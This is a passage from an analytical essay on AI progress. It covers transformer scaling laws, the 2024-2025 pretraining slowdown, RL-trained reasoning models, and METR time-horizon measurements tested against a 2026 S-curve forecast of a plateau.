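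Next they trained both kinds of network at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each. The exponent for compute was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, it grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss decreased. A transformer without the improvements made after 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so nearly all the change in the exponent came with the original transformer design.

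The gain from Chinchilla's balance of data and parameters also grows with scale, but for a different reason. As the compute budget increases, the older advice departs further from the best ratio. The gains below are extrapolated to typical 2023 budgets. Because the gains multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
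| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate, and it is very uncertain. It is an extrapolation to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, tens of thousands of times more than the largest experiments used. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Even so, the two changes whose benefits grow with scale accounted for most of the gain in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried.

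If most of the algorithmic gain comes from older ideas that improve efficiency more at larger scale, algorithmic progress would slow whenever investment did. This would weaken a common way of forecasting effective compute, used by Genewein and colleagues, that treats algorithms and investment as separate factors. The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of hypothetical models can gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs and nothing when compared with ordinary transformers.

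### Looking for a successor in small experiments

The results also make it risky to compare architectures on small datasets, as Hestness and colleagues advised. The two studies are compatible, because Hestness and colleagues compared recurrent language models only with one another. Exponents seem to change little within a family of architectures but can change between families. A successor to the transformer would probably come from another family, where small tests are least reliable.

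Suppose a new architecture needs twice as much compute as a transformer at 10¹⁸ operations, but its exponent improves on the transformer's by the same ratio as the transformer's improved on the LSTM's. A laboratory that tested it only at 10¹⁸ operations would reject it, even though it would match the transformer at about 6 × 10¹⁸ and be about 250 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as harder to use, but their own work suggests a partial solution. They detected the transformer's steeper slope in three days on eight GPUs by training small models of several sizes. Researchers could compare new candidates' slopes in the same way, as they could have done with neural and phrase-based translation. However, nobody knows the best training settings for a new architecture, and bad settings can hide a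 good slope. Small experiments can therefore help choose candidates, but a convincing test would still need a lot of compute.

The transformer set translation records after a few days of training, so it was not a hidden candidate of this kind. But those scores did not measure how quickly it improved with scale, so they gave little indication of how capable it would become.

### Shift or evolution

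The transformer replaced the standard architecture for translation systems and language models. This supports calling it a paradigm shift, since Genewein and colleagues give a completely new architecture as an example of one.

The case for calling the transformer an evolution is stronger. Vaswani and colleagues took attention from earlier translation systems and the shortcut connections between layers from image recognition. They also kept dropout and the encoder-decoder structure. The network still learned from examples through small changes to its weights, and developers still improved it with more data, parameters and compute. Other groups were also trying to avoid step-by-step computation, using convolutional networks such as ByteNet and ConvS2S, so part of the field already recognized it as an obstacle to remove. Dhar's history identifies general pretraining, rather than the transformer,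 as the next paradigm, and developers can pretrain an LSTM too.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer raised the exponent for compute by more than a third. If the transformer was only an evolution of deep learning, forecasters should not assume that evolutions leave the trend unchanged.

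## The pretraining slowdown and the rise of reasoning models, 2023 to 2025

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, each new OpenAI generation took 70 to 100 times the compute of the one before, and many people expected the next step to be as large. Instead, every model OpenAI released in the two years after GPT-4 was smaller, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* (2025). Meanwhile, developers learned that RL on problems with checkable answers could greatly improve a language model for little extra compute. Forecasters who relied on the old trend had to decide whether scaling up pretraining had stopped yielding worthwhile gains or whether a method that needed less compute had temporarily overtaken it.

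### The reports of a wall

In November 2024, unnamed employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told several publications that their next models were falling short of expectations. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* (2024) collects these accounts. OpenAI's next model, Orion, had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini was progressing more slowly than planned, and Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, which performed worse than its size and cost seemed to justify. A shortage of good new text was one likely cause. OpenAI tried pretraining Orion partly on synthetic data, text written by other models, and found that this made it too similar to its predecessors.

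Sam Altman of OpenAI answered that "there is no wall". Amodei saw no sign of levelling off, but said progress could stop at any time. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found the research company Safe Superintelligence, said that the age of scaling was over and that the field was back in an age of discovery. All three had a financial interest in their own positions, since Altman and Amodei were raising money for larger training runs and Sutskever's company was too small to compete on scale.

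That December, Sutskever received an award at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, for his 2014 translation paper. In his talk, he predicted that "pre-training as we know it will end", as quoted in the newsletter ExoBrain. He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, so the field had reached "peak data". This claim about the supply of text is compatible with the scaling law, because in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a fixed supply of data stops one of the error terms from shrinking. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, for example, a model of any size would have a loss of at least 1.85.

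OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, it cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and ten times as much per output token. In OpenAI's own comparison at launch, it did worse than o3-mini, a model about 50 times cheaper. A month and a half later, OpenAI said it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer API.

### Learning from checkable answers

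o3-mini was a reasoning model, trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had announced the first widely known reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024, two months before the reports of a wall. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 12%, with one attempt per problem.

OpenAI disclosed little about its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar one in January 2025, along with its model R1. The training repeats these steps:

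1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a contest question or a coding task with tests.
2. It writes several attempts. Each contains a chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before the answer.
3. The program scores each correct answer 1 and each wrong one 0. In DeepSeek's main experiment it also rewarded the right format, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.
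4. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the group. It then changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and is correct twice. If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. DeepSeek's algorithm subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so a correct attempt counts as +1.73 and a wrong one as −0.58. If all eight are wrong, each counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes, which is probably one reason it worked so well in 2024 and not with the weaker models of a few years earlier.

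DeepSeek first applied the method directly to a pretrained model, without showing it any examples of human reasoning. The model's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Over about 8,000 training steps, its average response grew from roughly 500 tokens to 9,000, although the reward did not depend on length. For the released version of R1, DeepSeek added some worked examples at the start and more training at the end. That version scored 79.8%, about the same as o1 at the time.

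### Why pretraining paused

GPT-4.5 might have disappointed people because gains from scaling had fallen below what the scaling law predicted, because compute had grown less than they believed, or because reasoning models already performed better at a lower price.

If the scaling law had bent, GPT-4.5's loss would lie above the fitted curve, but OpenAI didn't publish the loss. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* therefore uses benchmark scores. It starts with the relation between compute and scores in eight Llama 3 text models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of 2024. Because the models came out so close together, they probably differ much more in compute than in the quality of the methods. The paper extends this relation to a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction. The test is imperfect because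 OpenAI's later training stages had also improved since GPT-4 and could have raised the scores, but it provides no evidence of a bend.

The evidence that compute had grown slowly is better. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total was between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the increase was between 6-fold and 29-fold, and most people put it at about tenfold. A tenfold increase is only about half a generation on a logarithmic scale. No other company had gone much further. The first model above 10²⁶ operations in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, which came out the same month as GPT-4.5.

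A full step was hardly practical at the time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied around half of them for three months, but the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Even GPT-4.5 needed more chips than any single cluster had, so OpenAI split the training across several.

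Reasoning training offered a cheaper way to improve models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which covers all later stages. The new methods let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training achieve as much as $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training.

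OpenAI took this route with GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT to use less than its predecessor, though the exact numbers are uncertain. Most other leading models released in the 2.5 years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The compute of the largest models would have grown 56-fold over that period if it had kept growing about fivefold a year. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

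Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, read this record in opposite ways, although neither argues that the scaling law has failed. Nesov was replying to *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* (2025), which argues that anyone who shortened their forecasts because pretraining kept beating expectations should lengthen them now that it has stalled. He objected that the compute of the largest training systems was still growing about 12-fold every two years, from 24,000 A100 chips in 2022 to 100,000 H100s in 2024 and 400,000 newer chips in 2026. One more such step, by 2028 or 2030, would take developers to at least 1,700 times the compute of the original GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 had covered only the first of the three steps needed. People had also compared GPT-4.5 with recent models that may already have used several times GPT-4's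 compute. In Nesov's view, they were judging a further increase of 120-fold or more by the effect of a threefold one.

According to Ord, the yearly increase in pretraining compute for leading models fell from more than tenfold to less than threefold. He thinks each tenfold increase also brings less practical benefit than before, possibly because developers have already used most books and are left with material such as Reddit comments. Training on more of that text would keep lowering the loss without making a model much more useful. He partly attributes the slowdown to the high cost of serving large models, and estimates that pretraining now contributes about half as much to AI progress as it did before GPT-4.

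The evidence up to mid-2025 fits an explanation in which compute was limited and reasoning training offered a way to improve models with less of it. This explanation does not require the scaling laws to have broken down. How useful the next tenfold increase in pretraining compute would be remained unclear after GPT-4.5, because OpenAI did not release it as a reasoning model. Finding out required applying reasoning training to a larger pretrained model.

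### How well RL scales

Scaling up RL took little compute in 2024, partly because developers had used so little RL before. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates how much further increases would improve performance. Its main data come from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots accuracy on the AIME against RL training compute, and the other plots it against inference compute, which the finished model uses to answer. Both charts have logarithmic horizontal axes and nearly straight lines, so every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. A later chart extends the RL line to o3, on another version of the test.

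| Models | Compute increased | Increase | Accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Inference | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1 | RL training | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3 | RL training | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

Accuracy rises about half as much for each tenfold increase in RL compute as for each tenfold increase in inference compute. Multiplying RL compute by R therefore has about the same effect as multiplying inference compute by √R. For example, 10 times the RL compute has about the same effect as 3.2 times the inference compute, and 10,000 times the RL compute has about the same effect as 100 times the inference compute.

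Ord checks this rule against charts of accuracy against tokens used. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same accuracy, as the rule predicts. On tests of programming and graduate-level science, GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3. The GPT-5 result is weaker support because Ord has no figure for the model's RL compute and can only say that another tenfold increase would fit.

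Compared with pretraining, RL looks even worse. Ord cites two earlier estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute is worth about as much as a 100-fold increase in training compute. By his rule, RL compute would have to grow by the square of 1,000, or a millionfold, to match one GPT generation. Such increases were affordable only while RL was a tiny part of the total:

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute, if pretraining is 1 | Increase in total |
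|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 450% |

A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 its Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning (RL) as for pretraining. Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while total training compute had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by about a million. He therefore expected only one or two more tenfold increases, after which inference would be the only kind of compute left to scale. Developers pay for inference with every query but for training only once. When Anthropic turned Claude Sonnet 3.6 into what was probably its first reasoning model, Sonnet 3.7, most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. RL added much less when the length of the chain of thought was held fixed.

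Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees that much of the benefit of RL comes through longer outputs, but considers the data thin. Ord estimated the slopes from a few data points, mostly from one contest and one company's models. The slopes may also depend on the training method. In one study, a newer RL algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one on comparable tests, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost.

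DeepSeek's results suggest a reason for the shallow slope. The length of its model's responses grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so total compute grew roughly with the square of that number. A hundred times the compute therefore allowed only ten times as many steps. If this explains the slope, developers who kept responses shorter might get better returns.

The exchange rate between RL and inference also applies only to tasks that a model can already solve by thinking for longer. Epoch AI points out that RL enables some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference.

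Inference is getting cheaper too. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same accuracy with about 5 million. Because its tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs 100 times too much becomes affordable in two to three years, unless smaller models match larger ones only on benchmarks.

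Ord's tenfold-for-threefold rule therefore describes OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025 reasonably well, but it is a weak basis for predicting later ones. His argument about compute is stronger because it holds for any slope. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, scaling it further adds substantially to total training compute. Epoch AI had made the same point in September 2025 but reached a different forecast. It expected post-training compute to grow rapidly for little more than another year, and total training compute to start growing again after that.

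### Larger pretraining runs return

The first signs came late in 2025. When Google released Gemini 3 in November, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited better pretraining as well as better post-training. According to ExoBrain, he called the improvement over Gemini 2.5 the largest the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". Better pretraining doesn't necessarily mean more compute, but Nesov estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 used 8 to 15 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and regards them as the first models to combine pretraining on that scale with up-to-date reasoning training.

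In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a class larger and more expensive than its Opus models. Anthropic's system card describes "a striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. Outside estimates put its training compute at around 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times GPT-4's and close to the long-run trend. You had not expected a new pretraining run of that size until 2027. On Anthropic's internal index of general capability, the rate of progress rose by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on where the new trend starts. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research but withholds the details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from size and how much from better methods.

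GPT-4.5 had been too expensive for what it could do, but there was evidently a market for the Mythos class. Anthropic released one of these models, Fable, to the general public on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes it as the company's first new pretrained model in over a year. In Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), co-founder Greg Brockman calls it "a faster, sharper thinker for fewer tokens" than GPT-5.4.

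Brockman's description fits a forecast from 2025. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* argues that long chains of thought would eventually make reasoning models so expensive to serve that a larger model needing fewer tokens would be cheaper. Funding for larger runs also continued. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

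Nesov was therefore right that GPT-4.5 was too small a step to show that pretraining had reached its limit. Ord may still be right that each tenfold increase in compute improves models less than it did before GPT-4, since the larger runs also used better methods and more RL, which may account for some of their gains.

### Who expected reasoning models

The main ideas were public well before o1. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go player in 2016, combined a neural network with RL and a search before each move. In 2021 Andy Jones measured how much training compute a board-game program could save by using more compute during play. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues improved a language model by training it on whichever of its own explanations led to correct answers. Noam Brown, who had built champion poker programs that searched before they acted, joined OpenAI in 2023 and said he would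 try to make such methods general. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that models would soon make large gains by learning to think for much longer.

These people identified the direction, and some of them were working on it. Forecasts that correctly predicted both when it would work and how large the gain would be are harder to find. A forecaster who waited for signs that pretraining was stalling would have been too late, because o1 came out before the reports about Orion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was probably still training GPT-4.5, or had only just finished, when it announced o1.

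Reasoning training changed what developers scaled up to improve their models, and it gave the models a source of knowledge other than human text. Amodei therefore had some reason to call it a new paradigm, but later events suggest it was an evolution, which is also how it is classified under the DeepMind criteria. Companies stopped improving their phrase-based systems when neural translation took over, but after o1, developers went back to enlarging the pretrained model, partly because RL works better on a stronger one.

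## A forecast of a plateau tested against the models of 2026

Reasoning training greatly improved language models in little more than a year. If that was a one-time gain, and pretraining had already slowed, progress would soon level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 paper by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, makes a case for this. It fits curves to data from the evaluation group METR. The curves give dates and ceilings, so they can be checked against later models.

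### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which expresses an AI agent's ability as the length of task it can complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. The original 170 tasks mostly involved software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

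1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

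p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is 50%. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent has a 67% chance of success on a one-hour task, 33% on a four-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

The horizon describes how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may still succeed reliably at some tasks of that length and fail reliably at others. GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed at another third. The human times are for people new to a project, so an employee who knew the code might need much less time.

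Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They predicted that within five years, AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

### The case for an S-curve

Ge and colleagues fitted a symmetric S-curve to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 leading models, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this fit the horizon's growth had peaked eight months before they published. METR had also fitted an S-curve to earlier data and found an inflection point far in the future.

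The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, and that of METR's exponential was 340. This comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they fitted their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 20% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon counts about 1,000 times as much as a 20% error on GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon, so the last few models largely determine the S-curve. Their horizons had risen a little more slowly, from 94 minutes for o3 in April to 173 minutes in November, a doubling time of about eight months.

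To explain why progress might look exponential and then stop, Ge and colleagues also split a model's ability into two parts:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

- b is base ability, from pretraining and the later stages other than reasoning training.
- r is reasoning ability, which is zero for models without reasoning training.
- γ₁ and γ₂ are constants that set how much each part contributes.

In their preferred version, base ability b and reasoning ability r each follow an S-curve over time. The fit puts the inflection point of b on 21 November 2024 and that of r on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

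Their theorem concerns a simpler case, in which ability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Ability grows exponentially before the first inflection, keeps growing at a declining rate until the last, and then levels off. Suppose there are three technologies and ability at first doubles every four months. After the first technology levels off, doubling takes about six months, and after the second it takes about twelve. After the third, growth stops. Noisy data from any stage before that could look exponential, and nothing in the curve shows whether a fourth technology is coming.

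Ge and colleagues offered this as a rival hypothesis to show how fragile the exponential forecast was. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they were not trying to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The test below therefore covers the curves they fitted but not their broader warning.

### Testing the ceiling

A symmetric S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here falls on 6 June 2025. o3, released seven weeks before that date, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released about five weeks after it, had a horizon of 109 minutes. Since the curve typically differs from a model's horizon by only about five minutes, its value at the inflection was probably a little over 100 minutes. Its ceiling was therefore about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

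Claude Opus 4.5 was already above it. METR had added the model to its published results on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, with an estimated horizon of 289 minutes. But the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this was weak evidence by itself.

METR then revised its tasks and reported that the new set raised o3's horizon from 94 to 121 minutes and GPT-5's from 138 to 214. Interpolating between the two revised horizons gives about 163 minutes on 6 June 2025, so a curve with the same inflection date would have a ceiling of about 5.4 hours. The later models should be compared with this higher ceiling.

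| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval | Multiple of the 5.4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | at least 3.0 |

The models of 2026 showed that the single S-curve was wrong. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than twice its ceiling, though the low end of the model's interval just reached the ceiling. The whole interval for Mythos Preview was above the ceiling. In November 2026, METR published results from a new set with much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take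 a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is about seven times the ceiling.

The two-part model is harder to refute. After June 2026 both of its S-curves are past their halfway points, so neither part can double again, and total ability must stay below four times its June level. METR's seven-month trend, extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reaches about six hours in June, which puts the limit at 24 hours. The revised tasks could raise that to about 37 hours, only slightly below GPT-6 Astra's result. But Ge and colleagues think base ability had already levelled off. If so, only reasoning could still grow, and the limit would be about 12 hours, or 19 with the revised tasks. The model as they fitted it is therefore very probably wrong too.

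Ge and colleagues' assumption that the cost of scaling had ended the growth of base ability also looks wrong, because developers returned to larger pretraining runs in late 2025 and 2026. Someone could still fit a new version of the forecast with a later inflection point for reasoning or with a third S-curve, but without fixed dates the general idea predicts very little.

METR's seven-month trend also did badly. Extended from the same 173 minutes, it predicts about 10.5 hours for November 2026, roughly a quarter of what GPT-6 Astra achieved. Ge and colleagues were right that the forecast was fragile, although it turned out to be too low.

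Ajeya Cotra, an experienced forecaster, made a similar mistake in January 2026, when she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged this much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* reported that growth had sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, which is still about tenfold a year.

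### Telling an S-curve from an exponential

When people suggest an S-curve, METR replies that growth in the time horizon has shown no sign of slowing, and that small differences in early data can produce "wildly different" ceilings. Two S-curves that start with the same growth rate but have ceilings of 20 and 200 hours still differ in growth rate by less than 5% when the horizon is one hour, far less than anyone can detect with intervals as wide as METR's. The argument applies equally to anyone who infers from early data that no ceiling is near.

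Longer tasks would help, but they are scarce. The first set had 14 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and the revised set had 31 out of 228. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. To time one, a skilled contractor has to spend a day or more on it and succeed. A long task also has to be a single piece of work, not many short problems combined, and a program has to be able to score it. When a model solves nearly all the available tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the revised set.

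Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect individual models' horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that shifted all the models together would also shift the S-curve's ceiling, so the forecast would still fail. METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time, but this has not been tested.

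It is also unclear whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models moved through the easier range mostly in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years was less impressive than it looked. Growth since then has been faster, even though each multiple of human time was a harder step.

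Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*, arguing that no available scale measures ability in equal units, so claims of exponential growth or of a wall have no firm basis. This is a serious problem for inflection points, because stretching the scale can move or remove them. It does not affect the test of the ceiling, because a model that exceeds the supposed maximum does so on any scale that keeps the models in the same order.

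### Has progress sped up?

Ge and colleagues concluded that exponential growth would need further breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning training. AI systems might help to produce them. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for signs of such help, using internal data and about 15 interviews.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

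Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Even a figure of 1.1 would mean that progress had not slowed.

A single jump could also raise the average rate without making later progress faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could show only a single jump at Mythos Preview, but thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well. If the jump came from a larger model, repeating it would take another large increase in compute.

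METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other causes mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

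The attribution implies a very large effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, reasons in steps:

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of the work done, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done.
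3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the figure needed today may be about ten.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with this. But the result depends heavily on the second step. If researchers' work counted for a third and experiments for two-thirds, the range would be eight to 27 instead of four to nine. AI assistance would then have to be more effective to explain the acceleration, or something else would have to explain part of it.

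### Work that is hard to check

Nearly all of these measurements use tasks with clear answers. Those are also the easiest tasks to train on with RL, so progress on them may overstate progress on other tasks. METR's November update included some work that requires judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

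Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the METR trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, time horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal estimate for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. The comparison is indirect because Naam converted scores on a general index into METR horizons instead of using METR's measurements. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's and may include some that nobody could complete.

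A shorter horizon on messy work does not by itself mean slower growth. In earlier studies of other fields, METR found that time horizons differed greatly in length but followed similar exponential trends. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continued, models could keep improving quickly on checkable tasks but much more slowly at research that depends on judgement. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish this, just as a few models from 2025 were not enough to establish a plateau.

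## The proposed successors to large language models

Many AI researchers expect that something else will have to replace or supplement large language models. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey on the future of AI research. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics and about half from North America. They chose to take part, so they may not represent the field.

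The results of 2026 make the majority's view look less secure. Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. But the survey's wording makes it hard to judge whether the majority was right. If "current AI approaches" meant larger pretrained models, the respondents could be right even if reinforcement learning has since supplied what those models lacked. The best models of November 2026 also still fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee.

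### World models

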